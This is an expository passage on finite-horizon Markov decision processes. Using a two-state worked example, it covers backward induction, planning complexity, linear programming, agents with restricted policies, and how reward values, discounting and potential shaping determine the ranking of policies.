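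The worst policy in the example is ba. Changing its step 1 action from b to a raises the value in state 1 from 1.4 to 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Changing its step 2 action from a to b raises the value in state 1 at that step from 0.8 to 1. The policies aa (first change only), bb (second change only), and ab (both changes) all dominate ba.

If no action has a positive advantage under a policy, the policy's value in each state equals the maximum of its action values there. Its values then satisfy the Bellman optimality equations, so the policy is optimal. Therefore, if a policy is not optimal, changing its action in a single state at a single step can improve it, and an agent that keeps making improvements will not stop at a policy that is better than its neighbors but not optimal.

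Policy iteration repeats such improvements until none remain. In its most common version, each round switches the policy to the action with the highest advantage in every state. With a finite horizon, this takes at most H rounds. The first round corrects every choice at the last step, where action values do not depend on the policy. The second round corrects the choices one step earlier, and so on. Backward induction gets the same result in a single pass.

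Without a fixed horizon, there is no last step to start from. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) reports that policy iteration can then need exponentially many rounds if the discount factor is part of the input. For any fixed discount factor, the number of rounds is polynomially bounded.

### The cost of finding a best policy

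Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions in each. For every step, state and action, backward induction averages over up to S next states, so the work is at most proportional to H × S² × A. *Integrated optimization of operations and capacity planning under uncertainty for drayage procurement* (2025) uses this bound to estimate the computation needed to plan container transport.

A decision process with S states, A actions and H steps has A^(SH) deterministic policies. With 10 states, 3 actions and 5 steps, there are about 7 × 10^23 policies, and backward induction finds the best one with about 1,500 multiplications. This is three times as many as evaluating a single policy takes, because the algorithm tries three actions in each state instead of one.

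Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Algorithms for Finite-horizon Markov Decision Processes*, proved that an ordinary computer cannot do much better. In the worst case, it must look up at least on the order of S²A rewards and probabilities, even if it only has to find a nearly optimal policy and may fail one time in ten. This bound is a factor of H below what backward induction needs. Their quantum algorithm needs about S²√A × H lookups, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 actions, the factor that depends on the number of actions falls from 10,000 to 100.

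These figures assume the transition probabilities are known. If the agent can only sample transitions, it must estimate the probabilities, and the number of samples it needs depends on the desired accuracy ε. *A Bit of Freedom Goes a Long Way* credits Sidford and colleagues with an algorithm that needs about H³SA/ε² samples, which matches known lower bounds up to logarithmic factors. For the process above and an accuracy of 0.1, the formula gives 375,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Luo and colleagues list the same lower bound but give H⁴ instead of H³ in the upper bound for ordinary computers.

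### When planning becomes hard

In complexity theory, a problem counts as easy if an algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the length of its description. Finite-horizon planning is easy in this sense when the number of steps is at most polynomial in the size of the process. Balaji and colleagues credit Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) with proving that it is then P-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time and that parallel computing probably does not speed it up much.

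The result changes if the rewards and transitions are the same at every step and the description gives H as an ordinary number. A horizon of one billion takes ten digits to write, but backward induction needs a billion rounds. Balaji and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given first action is optimal is EXPTIME-complete in this setting, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the number of digits. The question had been open since 1987. One obstacle to a faster method is that the optimal choices can depend on the number of steps remaining in ways too complicated to summarize briefly.

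Planning also becomes harder if the agent cannot respond to the state. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions* (2026) considers an agent that must choose its whole sequence of actions in advance. Deciding whether some sequence reaches a given expected return is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for a large class of problems that researchers believe to be hard. The proof turns a logical formula into a process in which chance first selects one of the formula's clauses, and each action then sets one variable to true or false. An agent that sees the selected clause needs to satisfy only that one, but a sequence fixed in advance has to work for all of them. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is believed to be harder still, for agents that see only part of the state but can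 remember what they have seen.

Finding a policy in the middle of the order can also be harder than finding one at the top. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) proves that deciding whether some deterministic policy has exactly a given value is NP-complete. The proof uses the problem of finding a route that visits every point on a map exactly once. For example, if visits to three points earn rewards of 1, 4 and 16, a three-step route earns exactly 21 only if it visits each point once. Backward induction can quickly find the highest possible total, but it discards the information needed to tell whether 21 is attainable.

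### The linear programming form

A linear program maximizes a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. Zhong and Ye trace its use for Markov decision processes to Alan Manne's work in 1960. For a finite horizon, Mifrani and Noll take as variables the visit counts x_t(s, a), the probability that the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a. Given a start distribution μ, the counts cannot be negative and must satisfy

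Σ_a x_1(s, a) = μ(s)

Σ_a x_{t+1}(s', a) = Σ_{s,a} P_t(s' | s, a) x_t(s, a)

The second equation sets the probability of being in a state equal to the probability of arriving there. The program maximizes the expected return, Σ_{t,s,a} r_t(s, a) x_t(s, a). If bb starts in state 1, the count for b is 1 at step 1 and ½ at step 2, so the return is 1 × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5.

The possible visit counts form a many-sided solid whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear function on such a solid always reaches its maximum at a corner, which again shows that randomization is unnecessary. This argument applies to one start distribution at a time. If a state has no chance of occurring, the linear program does not determine what to do there, whereas backward induction finds a best action in every state at every step. However, the linear program can include further constraints, such as a limit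 on expected spending.

Older general algorithms for linear programs are only weakly polynomial. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that their number of operations can grow with the number of digits in the data. A strongly polynomial algorithm has a bound on operations that depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Backward induction has this property when the problem description lists every step, since it performs about HS²A operations however long the numbers are.

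In October 2026, Zhong and Ye still called it an open problem whether a strongly polynomial algorithm exists for all linear programs. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released one on November 24. The algorithm changes little for ordinary finite-horizon planning, but it also covers problems with added linear constraints, which backward induction alone cannot handle. For discounted processes without a fixed end, it removes the need to hold the discount factor fixed. Kalai also reports a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player stochastic games in which the players have opposite interests and can see everything that has happened.

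## When only some policies are allowed

The argument that a best policy exists relies on combining policies state by state, which some restrictions still allow. If a safety rule forbids one action in one state, backward induction takes the maximum over the remaining actions and still finds a policy that dominates every other permitted one. The argument can fail when a restriction ties choices together, so that the action in one state or at one step also determines the action in another.

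### An agent without a clock

Suppose the agent in the two-state example has no clock and no memory. It cannot tell how many steps remain, so it has to use the same rule at both steps, which leaves only two deterministic policies, aa and bb. With x = 0.8, aa is better from state 1 (1.6 against 1.5) and bb is better from state 2 (1 against 0.8). Neither is best from both states, and the agent cannot follow their combination, ab.

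Randomizing does not produce a best policy either. Let the agent take b with probability q whenever it is in state 1. At the last step,

V_2(1) = 0.8(1 − q) + q = 0.8 + 0.2q

An agent that starts in state 2 collects only this amount, so V_1(2) = 0.8 + 0.2q. From state 1,

V_1(1) = (1 − q)(0.8 + V_2(1)) + q(1 + ½V_2(1)) = 1.6 − 0.1q²

Raising q always raises the value from state 2, which is highest at q = 1, and lowers the value from state 1, which is highest at q = 0. Any two of these policies are therefore incomparable.

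Over a long horizon, an agent that can't tell which step it is on can lose almost half the return. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) compares policies that ignore the step with policies that depend on it. In a version of its example, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 1/H, or leave for a reward of 1 and collect nothing afterward. If the agent knows the step, it can stay until the last one and then leave, for a total of 2 − 1/H. Always staying earns 1, and so does leaving at once. An agent that leaves with a fixed probability at each step does a little better, but even with the best probability, about 1.8/H, it earns only about 1.3 when H is large.

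### Choosing with a start distribution

A start distribution again makes the order total. If p is the probability that the system starts in state 1, aa still beats bb only when p is above 2/3. But the best randomized rule often beats both. Its expected return is

p(1.6 − 0.1q²) + (1 − p)(0.8 + 0.2q)

which is highest at q = (1 − p)/p if p is at least 1/2, and at q = 1 otherwise. At p = 2/3, aa and bb tie at about 1.33, and a fair coin toss at each step earns 1.35.

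The coin helps because it sometimes leads the agent to follow a policy that the restriction rules out. From state 1, tossing it at each step is equivalent to drawing one of the four policies aa, ab, ba and bb with equal probability. From that state, ab and ba average 1.6, while aa and bb average only 1.55. An agent that tossed a single coin before the start and kept to the result would never follow ab or ba, and would gain nothing over aa or bb at p = 2/3.

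### States that look alike

Limited sensors restrict policies in the same way as a missing clock. If two states produce the same reading, an agent that reacts only to its current reading has to treat them alike. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows how much reward an agent can lose this way, using an example with two states that look alike and two actions, A and B. Taking A in the first state or B in the second gives a reward of R and moves the system to the other state. The wrong action in either state gives −R and leaves the system where it is.

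They used an infinite horizon with discounting, but the example works just as well with ten steps and R = 1:

| Agent | Return from the first state | Return from the second state |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state | 10 | 10 |
| Always takes A | −8 | −10 |
| Tosses a fair coin at each step | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates A, B, A, B, … | 10 | 8 |

Raising R can make the losses arbitrarily large. Alternating between actions works well but requires keeping track of time, which Singh and colleagues exclude as a form of memory.

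They also proved that an agent with limited sensors may have no policy that is best from every state. In a one-step version of their proof, two states again look alike, action A gives a reward of 100 in the first and −100 in the second, and B does the reverse. An agent that takes A with probability p has an expected reward of 200p − 100 from the first state and 100 − 200p from the second. Raising p increases the first value and lowers the second, so no choice of p is best from both states.

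### Function approximation and the case against discounting

Most large problems have too many states to store an action for each one. A program instead computes its actions using a smaller set of adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. This is called function approximation. Changing a weight to improve the action in one state usually changes the actions in others.

Naik and colleagues based their case against discounting on this problem, as it arises in continuing tasks, which have an infinite horizon. Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959 that, with a table, some policy has the highest discounted value in every state. A program that uses function approximation usually cannot represent that policy. In general, each policy it can represent has a higher value than some other representable policy in one state and a lower value in another, so "best representable policy" has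 no clear meaning without an explicit objective.

The agent without a clock has the same problem even though its rewards are not discounted, so discounting cannot be the root cause. The problem arises from requiring one policy to be best in every state when the available policies have linked choices. Naik and colleagues exempt tasks that end, but this exemption also depends on a start distribution, because without one aa and bb remain incomparable.

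For continuing tasks, the paper recommends maximizing the average reward per step. This is equivalent to maximizing the average of a policy's discounted values, with each state weighted by the fraction of time the policy spends there. That average equals the policy's average reward divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, so γ has no effect on the ranking. Common learning algorithms instead pick the action with the highest discounted value in each state separately, so γ can change which policy they choose. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 five steps later. It takes the smaller reward if γ is low and the larger one if γ is high.

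Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, also favor average reward, without responding to Naik and colleagues directly. If every policy eventually settles into a single group of recurring states, its average reward is the same from every start state, so nobody has to choose weights for the start states. But they also list advantages of discounting. With discounting, repeatedly applying the Bellman equations converges whatever the structure of the process, and estimates from samples vary less. Average reward also ignores any reward received before the policy settles into its recurring states. If a task that ends is modeled by adding a final state with reward 0 forever, all policies have an average reward of 0.

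For tasks that end, they add a reset step that sends the system back to a random start. In a process with H steps, the average reward then equals the expected return divided by H + 1. The ranking is therefore exactly the start-state order, and it still depends on the start weights that average reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

Naik and colleagues also write that an explicit objective guarantees a best representable policy under any representation. This is true of any finite set of policies, but an infinite set may have no best member. For example, many neural networks output probabilities that can get close to 0 but never reach it. Suppose the agent without a clock always starts in state 1 and q must be above 0. Then q = 0.01 is better than q = 0.1, q = 0.001 is better still, and no permitted q is best. The practical loss is negligible because the return can get arbitrarily close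 to 1.6.

### Why the usual algorithms go wrong

Even when a restricted set has a best policy, backward induction may not find it. For the agent without a clock, it would still return ab, with a value of 1.8 from state 1, although no policy available to this agent has a value above 1.6 there. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier call this kind of error "delusional bias" in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*. Each update uses the best action at its own state, without checking whether any single representable policy takes all of those actions. The resulting estimates can be too high or too low, and learning can become unstable or diverge.

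Gradual improvement can fail too. In *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, DeWeese and Qu (2026) study an agent with two states, left and right, that must choose right with the same probability θ in both. Changing state costs 2, staying on the left costs 1 and staying on the right costs nothing. The horizon is infinite, and the discount factor is 0.8. Always choosing right has a total discounted cost of 2 from the left state and 0 from the right state. Always choosing left has a total discounted cost of 5 from the left state and 6 from the right state. θ = 1 is best from both states, even among unrestricted policies.

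An agent that starts at θ = 0 and makes small improvements will nevertheless stay there. From the left state, one move right followed by a return to the old habit costs 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8, which is 1.8 more than staying. From the right state, one such move saves 1.2. With a 60 percent chance of starting on the left, the discounted numbers of visits to the two states are 4.6 and 0.4, so cost initially rises with θ at a rate of

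4.6 × 1.8 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 7.8

If the agent could change its action in each state separately, it would avoid this difficulty. It would first switch to moving right in the right state, where this helps immediately, and could then stay there without penalty. After that change, crossing from the left would incur a penalty of 2 instead of 5.

DeWeese and Qu solve this by testing a new action for k steps in a row before returning to the old policy. From the left state, three moves right cost slightly more than staying (5.07 against 5), but four cost less (4.46). They prove that the method's gap to the best deterministic policy in the restricted set shrinks exponentially as k grows.

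*Learning Policies with External Memory* credits Littman with proving that finding the best policy for an agent without memory is NP-hard, so a method that is fast in all cases is unlikely to exist. Memoryless policies still often perform fairly well, and some standard learning algorithms find good ones.

### When limited information costs nothing

Colaço Carr and colleagues give an exact condition under which an agent with limited information can do as well as one that sees everything. The limited agent knows the current step but retains only some feature of the history, such as the last few observations, so it must act the same way after any two histories of the same length that share that feature. The result covers numeric rewards and some preferences that no reward function expresses.

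Each history that can occur has a set of actions that are optimal when the agent knows the whole history. The agent with limited information has an optimal policy if and only if, within every group of histories it cannot tell apart, these sets share at least one action. This is because a policy is optimal exactly when it takes only optimal actions after every history that can occur. The agent must act the same way after every history in a group, so under an optimal policy each action it takes must be optimal for all of them. Conversely, choosing a shared action in every group gives an optimal policy.

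It is not enough for each pair of histories to share an optimal action. If the optimal actions after three histories are a or b, b or c, and a or c, each pair shares an optimal action, but no action is optimal after all three.

In the two-state example, an agent that knows the step but not the state can still act optimally. Suppose both actions are available in state 2 and have the same effect there. Then a is optimal in both states at step 1 and b is optimal in both at step 2, so the agent can follow ab whichever state it is in.

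Colaço Carr and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is hard to check, because doing so requires knowing the optimal actions in advance. They therefore add a test that is sufficient but not necessary. Numeric rewards pass it if the reward depends only on the feature and the action, and if the current feature and action determine both the probabilities of the next observation and how the feature will change. The feature then serves as the state of an ordinary Markov decision process.

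The condition concerns policies that are optimal among all policies, including those that use the full history. A restricted set can have a best member that is not optimal in this sense. Varying x for the agent without a clock shows the difference. The condition does not apply to this agent, because the condition groups only histories of the same length, but the same reasoning works. The agent has an optimal policy only if one action is optimal in state 1 at both steps. That action must be b, the optimal action at step 2, and b is optimal at step 1 only if x is at most 1/2.

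| Value of x | Choosing between aa and bb | Choosing any fixed q |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/2 | bb is best, and optimal among all policies | The same |
| Above 1/2, up to 2/3 | bb is best, but ab is better | The same |
| Above 2/3, up to 3/4 | bb is best, but ab is better | No policy is best from both states |
| Above 3/4 | No policy is best from both states | No policy is best from both states |

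At x = 0.6, for example, bb is worth 1.5 from state 1 and 1 from state 2, while aa is worth 1.2 and 0.6. No randomized rule beats bb from either state. An agent with a clock would do better from state 1 by following ab, which is worth 1.6 there.

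## How the reward numbers fix the order

In the two-state example, the best policy from state 1 is ab when x = 0.8 and bb when x = 0.4. In both cases, action b gives the largest reward, action a gives a smaller one, and state 2 gives none. The best policy therefore depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their ranking. The effect of their sizes follows from a formula for the expected return.

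### Returns as weighted counts

The linear program for finding a best policy maximizes the sum of the rewards weighted by visit counts. For a policy π with visit counts x_t^π(s, a), this sum equals the expected return J(π), because the agent receives r_t(s, a) exactly when it takes action a in state s at step t. (Visit counts always have a subscript, unlike the reward x.)

J(π) = Σ_{t,s,a} r_t(s, a) x_t^π(s, a)

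Mifrani and Noll derive this formula by expanding the backward recursion over all future states and steps.

The counts depend on the policy, the transition probabilities, the horizon and the start, but not on the rewards. One can compute them before anyone has chosen a reward function, and the rewards then serve as weights. In the example the rewards are the same at both steps, so we can add up the counts for the two steps. From state 1 they are:

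| Policy | Uses of a | Uses of b | Visits to state 2 | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2x |
| ab | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + x |
| ba | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 + x/2 |
| bb | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The counts in each row add up to 2, the number of steps.

For a fixed policy, the return is linear in the rewards, so doubling every reward doubles the return, and averaging two reward functions averages their returns. The return is generally not linear in the transition probabilities, as Grand-Clément points out. For example, suppose action b leads back to state 1 with probability p, and an agent takes b whenever it can for three steps. Its expected return from state 1 is 2 + p², because the probability of staying in state 1 twice in a row is p².

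This difference makes uncertain rewards easier to plan for than uncertain transitions. If a planner knows only that the true reward function is on a finite list, a linear program over the visit counts finds the policy with the best worst-case return. When the transitions are uncertain, comparably simple results in Grand-Clément's notes require extra assumptions.

### Three switches in the example

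The four policies form six pairs, three of which keep the same order for every x between 0 and 1. Policy ab ranks above aa, and bb ranks above ba, because b gives a higher reward than a at the last step. Policy ab also ranks above ba because 1 + x is greater than 1 + x/2.

The other three pairs switch order as x rises. Taking b at step 1 earns 1 − x more than taking a, but half the time it wastes step 2. If the agent plans to take b at step 2, wasting that step loses a reward of 1, for an average loss of 1/2. Policy ab therefore overtakes bb at x = 1/2, where 1 − x = 1/2. If the agent plans to take a at step 2, the average loss is only x/2, so aa overtakes ba at x = 2/3, where 1 − x = x/2. Policy aa has value 2x and bb has value 1.5, so aa overtakes bb at x = 3/4.

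| Value of x | Order from state 1, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | bb, ab, ba, aa |
| Between 1/2 and 2/3 | ab, bb, ba, aa |
| Between 2/3 and 3/4 | ab, bb, aa, ba |
| Above 3/4 | ab, aa, bb, ba |

Only the first switch changes which policy is best. Policy ab is best at both x = 0.6 and x = 0.9, so knowing only that ab is best isn't enough to tell these values apart, even though aa ranks last at one and second at the other.

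The rewards also determine whether dominance leaves any pair of policies incomparable. When the agent starts in state 2, or has only the last step left in state 1, a policy that ends in b always does better than one that ends in a. Below x = 3/4, bb also does better than aa when the agent starts in state 1, so bb dominates aa, and dominance ranks all four policies in the order shown in the table. The diamond, in which aa and bb are incomparable, appears only above 3/4.

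### Cells in the space of rewards

The same reasoning works for any environment. A reward function is a list of numbers, one for each action in each state at each step, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Two policies π and π' have equal returns when

Σ_{t,s,a} r_t(s, a) [ x_t^π(s, a) − x_t^π'(s, a) ] = 0

If their counts differ, this equation describes a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, like a line in a plane. π has the higher return on one side, and π' has the higher return on the other. The hyperplanes for all pairs of deterministic policies divide the space into cells, and the order is constant within each cell. Gradual changes in the rewards can reverse the order of two policies only by first making their returns equal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe such a change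 as rotating the reward function until two policies have equal returns.

If two reward functions lie in the same cell, so does every weighted average of them, because returns are linear in the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by −1 gives a reward function in the opposite cell, which reverses the order. A reward function chosen at random almost never gives equal returns to two policies with different counts. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a version of this result for policies that can be uniquely best.

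In the two-state example, the rewards for a, b and state 2 are three numbers, but adding a constant to all three does not change the order. The rewards can therefore be drawn in two dimensions, where each hyperplane is a line through a common point. The six pairs of policies produce only five lines, because aa ties with ab, and ba with bb, whenever a and b have the same reward. These lines divide the plane into ten wedges, so the rewards can produce ten different orders without ties. For a discounted process with two states and four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found 12 such orders, the number of wedges that six distinct lines through a point make.

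This depends on the list of policies being finite. If the list includes randomized policies, even a tiny change in x reverses the order of some pair. For example, at x = 0.6, bb ties with the policy that takes a at step 1 and then b with probability 3/4. Raising x slightly makes the randomized policy better, and lowering it slightly makes bb better.

### Using the cells

A designer who wants a particular order can search for a cell that has it. Abel and colleagues turn each comparison in the desired order into a linear inequality on the rewards and solve the inequalities with a linear program. Setting every reward to zero would make all policies tie, which satisfies every "at least as good" comparison, so they also require a minimum gap between policies that should not tie. Suppose the designer wants the order ab, bb, aa, ba from state 1, with gaps of at least 1. Rewards of 10 for a, 14 for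 b and 0 for state 2 give returns of 24, 21, 20 and 19.

The distance from a reward function to the nearest hyperplane shows how large errors in the rewards can be before the order changes. At x = 0.8, ab leads bb by 0.3. This gap equals the reward for a, minus half the reward for b, minus half the reward for state 2, so an error of up to ε in each reward can change it by at most 2ε. Errors below 0.15 therefore cannot reverse the order of ab and bb. The gap between aa and bb is 0.1 and can change by as much as 4ε, so errors of 0.025 can produce a tie. Over H steps, errors of up to ε can change the gap between any two policies by at most 2Hε.

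If only the best policy matters, one can ignore most of the hyperplanes and use a coarser map with one region for each policy that can be best. As x runs from 0 to 1 in the example, it passes through four cells but only two such regions, one for bb and one for ab. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, explore this map for discounted processes without a fixed end. Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary reward function, finds its optimal policy and works out the inequalities that rewards must satisfy for that policy to stay optimal. It then steps across each boundary of the region, finds the optimal policy on the other side and repeats until it finds no new policies. The running time grows in proportion to the number of policies that can be best, which is often very large.

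Some policies cannot be the unique best under any weights when the reward is a weighted sum of several criteria. Yang (2026), in *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, considers finite-horizon problems of this kind, where each plan has a total for each criterion. In an example about a shipping terminal, three of the possible totals are (0, 2), (1, 2) and (2, 2). The middle one is the average of the other two, so its return is the average of their returns for any weights, and it can tie for best but never be the only best. A plan's total can be the unique best for some weights only if it is a corner of the shape formed by all achievable totals and their averages.

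Yang applies this to a planner who must choose a set of permitted first actions before learning the weights. The restriction leaves the best achievable return unchanged for all weights if and only if plans that begin with a permitted action can still reach every corner. In the two-state example, the visit counts of all four policies are corners, so even ba, the worst policy at x = 0.8, is best for some rewards. If the rewards are 1 for a, 0.5 for b and 3 for state 2, ba returns 2.5 from state 1, more than any other policy.

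### How many reward numbers are free

Weng used the original version of the two-state example, which has a discount factor of 0.5 and no fixed end, to show the danger of choosing reward numbers arbitrarily. With rewards of 2 for b, 1 for a and 0 for state 2, always taking b has a value of 3.2 from state 1 and always taking a has a value of 2. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, the values are 16 for b and 18 for a. The rewards are in the same order in both cases, but the best policy is different.

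Discounted visit counts, which give each step half the weight of the one before, explain the reversal. An agent that always takes b collects b's reward 1.6 times and state 2's reward 0.4 times, while an agent that always takes a collects a's reward twice. If b's reward is 1, state 2's is 0 and a's is x, then always taking a is better when 2x > 1.6, or x > 0.8. Dividing the first set of rewards by 2 and the second by 10 puts them in this form, with x = 0.5 and x = 0.9, so b is better under the first set and a is better under the second.

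The division is harmless because it rescales every return by the same positive factor. In general, let a reward function take n different values, u_1 > u_2 > … > u_n, and let N_i be the expected number of times that a policy collects u_i. Its expected return is then

N_1 u_1 + N_2 u_2 + … + N_n u_n

With a fixed horizon, the counts N_i always add up to H. Subtracting u_n from every reward therefore lowers every policy's return by the same amount, H × u_n. Dividing the resulting rewards by u_1 − u_n then makes the highest reward 1 and the lowest 0 without changing the order. This result, which Weng published in 2012, leaves n − 2 numbers to choose. The two-state example has three levels, so x is the only number left to choose.

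When a reward function has only two values, the choice of numbers doesn't affect the order of policies, as long as the higher value stays higher. After rescaling the values to 1 and 0, a policy's return is the expected number of times it collects the higher reward. If a robot earns one amount for each step at its charging dock and a smaller amount for every other step, the order is the same whether these amounts are 1 and 0 or 100 and −3. The designer still has to decide which states and actions earn the higher amount.

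Weng notes an exception for processes with a state in which the agent stops acting, because the reward counts may then have different totals. Suppose a maze task ends when the agent reaches the exit. If the reward is 1 for the final move and 0 for all others, leaving in three moves and leaving in seven both return 1. If the reward is 0 for the final move and −1 for all others, the returns are −2 and −6, so the faster route is better. Stopping early is like receiving 0 at every remaining step, which can effectively add a third reward level to a task with two.

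### The same rewards in a different environment

A reward function fixes the order only for a given environment and discount factor. For example, suppose action b leads back to state 1 with probability p. Then bb is worth 1 + p from state 1, and ab is still worth 1 + x. With x = 0.6, ab is better when p = 0.5, but raising p to 0.7 makes bb better.

Different environments can have the same optimal actions for every reward function that depends only on the state and action. In *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, Batra (2026) works out exactly when this happens for discounted processes without a fixed end. With ten states, three actions in each and no transition probability equal to zero, specifying the transitions takes 270 numbers, and any such environment belongs to a 90-dimensional family that shares its optimal actions for all these rewards. If rewards can also depend on the next state,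 optimal actions almost always identify the transitions exactly, because the same reward numbers then have different averages in different environments.

Two environments can have the same optimal actions but different orders over the remaining policies. Batra shows that a single matrix converts every policy's values in one environment into its values in the other. This matrix can have negative entries, so one policy can dominate another in the first environment but not in the second.

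The horizon, which is part of the environment, also affects the order. At x = 0.6, the best first action from state 1 is a with two steps to go and b with three. With two steps, taking a and then b returns 1.6, while taking b twice returns 1.5. With three steps, the values of the first action, followed by the best choices afterward, are

a: 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2

b: 1 + ½ × 1.6 + ½ × 1 = 2.3

The agent loses one step when it moves to state 2. With two steps to go, the lost step would have been worth 1, so a 50% risk of losing it lowers the expected later return by 0.5, more than the extra 0.4 that b gives immediately. With three steps to go, losing a step lowers the best later return from 1.6 to 1, so the same risk lowers the expected later return by only 0.3, and b is the better action.

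The best first action from state 1 follows this pattern:

| Value of x | One step | Two steps | Three or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | b | b | b |
| Between 1/2 and 2/3 | b | a | b |
| Above 2/3 | b | a | a |

The last column reflects the average reward per step over a long run. An agent that always takes b spends two-thirds of its time in state 1 and earns 2/3 per step, while an agent that always takes a earns x. Results that connect long finite horizons to infinite ones are called turnpike theorems. *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (Piunovskiy, 2021) proves one for processes without discounting. If the horizon is long enough, every optimal decision outside a fixed number of final steps maximizes the long-run average reward. At x = 0.6, this means taking b until the last two steps, then a if the system is in state 1, and b again at the last step.

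The theorem requires that, as the horizon grows, the value of one additional step becomes nearly the same from every state. Processes that run in cycles can violate this condition. Suppose an agent chooses once between two routes into a cycle that gives a reward of 1 at every second step. One route enters the cycle just before a reward. The other enters just after a reward but gives a one-time bonus of 0.5. If the number of steps left in the cycle is odd, the first route collects 1 more from the cycle and is better by 0.5 overall. If the number is even, both routes collect the same amount from the cycle and the second is better by 0.5. Adding one step therefore reverses the order of the two routes, however long the horizon is.

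Discounting also shifts the thresholds. In Weng's version of the example, with discount factor γ, always taking a is better than always taking b when x is more than 2/(2 + γ). So at x = 0.75, always taking b is better if γ = 0.5, and always taking a is better if γ = 0.9.

A designer can compensate for a new discount factor by changing the rewards. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives a method that keeps the set of optimal policies the same in processes without a fixed end, but the method can change the order of the other policies. The paper leaves open whether another method could preserve the whole order. With a finite horizon and rewards that may differ from step to step, replacing each r_t(s, a) with γ^(t−1) r_t(s, a) and dropping the discount preserves the whole order, because every policy's expected return from the start stays the same.

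## Which changes to the reward leave the order unchanged

At x = 0.8, the rewards in the two-state example are 1 for b, 0.8 for a and 0 for state 2. Rewards of 10, 8 and 0 rank all policies the same way, and so do rewards of 3, 2.8 and 2. Two reward functions are order-equivalent if they rank all policies identically in a given environment, including policies that randomize. Four kinds of change preserve the order, each under a condition:

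| Change | New value of a policy | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply every reward by c | c V_t(s) | c is positive |
| Add k to every reward | V_t(s) + (H − t + 1)k | All runs have the same length |
| Add the change in a potential Φ | V_t(s) − Φ_t(s) | The final potential is zero |
| Move reward between next states, keeping the mean | V_t(s) | The transition probabilities stay the same |

### Scaling and adding a constant

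Multiplying every reward by c multiplies every value by c, so a positive c leaves the order of policies unchanged. But even a positive c can change how the agent's objective orders policies if that objective includes something besides reward. For example, some learning algorithms add a bonus for acting randomly, and doubling the rewards halves the weight of that bonus relative to the rewards.

Adding k to every reward raises every policy's value at step t by k times the number of steps remaining, so the order of policies stays the same. The constant can also differ from step to step, because every policy collects each step's constant exactly once.

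Adding a constant to every reward can change the order of policies if a run can end early. Suppose an agent can stop at once for a reward of 1 or continue for two steps at 0.4 each. Stopping is better because it returns 1 rather than 0.8. If the designer adds 1 to each reward, stopping returns 2 and continuing returns 2.8, because an agent that continues receives the added 1 twice. To avoid this, the designer can model stopping as a move to a state that has zero reward and lasts until the horizon, and add the constant there too. Stopping then returns 3 and is again the better choice.

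### Potential shaping

A robot that receives a reward only at the exit of a maze may wander for a long time before it learns anything. The designer could help by adding a small bonus for each step toward the exit. But if steps away from the exit carry no penalty, the robot can collect the bonus repeatedly by walking back and forth.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add hints to the reward without changing which policies are optimal. The designer gives each state a number, its potential, and adds to each reward the change in potential that the move produces. If the potential rises toward an exit, a step away from the exit subtracts as much as the step toward it added. They traced several known bugs in earlier reward-shaping methods to bonuses that did not have this form.

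The potential can also depend on the step, an extension that Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, credit to Devlin and Kudenko. For a finite horizon, let Φ_t(s) be the potential of state s at step t, with Φ_{H+1}(s) = 0 in every state. The shaped reward is

r'_t(s, a) = r_t(s, a) + Σ_{s'} P_t(s' | s, a) Φ_{t+1}(s') − Φ_t(s)

Along any run from step t to the end, the changes in potential add up to

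Φ_{H+1}(s_{H+1}) − Φ_t(s_t)

because all the potentials in between cancel. The final potential is zero, so the new value of every policy is V_t(s) − Φ_t(s). Shaping therefore subtracts the same table from every policy's table of values. The gap between any two policies stays the same in every state at every step, which preserves dominance, first-step dominance and every start-state order. It also preserves the order within any restricted set of policies, such as those of an agent without a clock. Adding a constant k is the special case Φ_t(s) = −(H − t + 1)k.

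One useful potential is the optimal value function V* itself. In the example, it changes the rewards in state 1 as follows and leaves those in state 2 at zero:

| Step | Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | b | 1 | −0.3 |
| 2 | a | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 2 | b | 1 | 0 |

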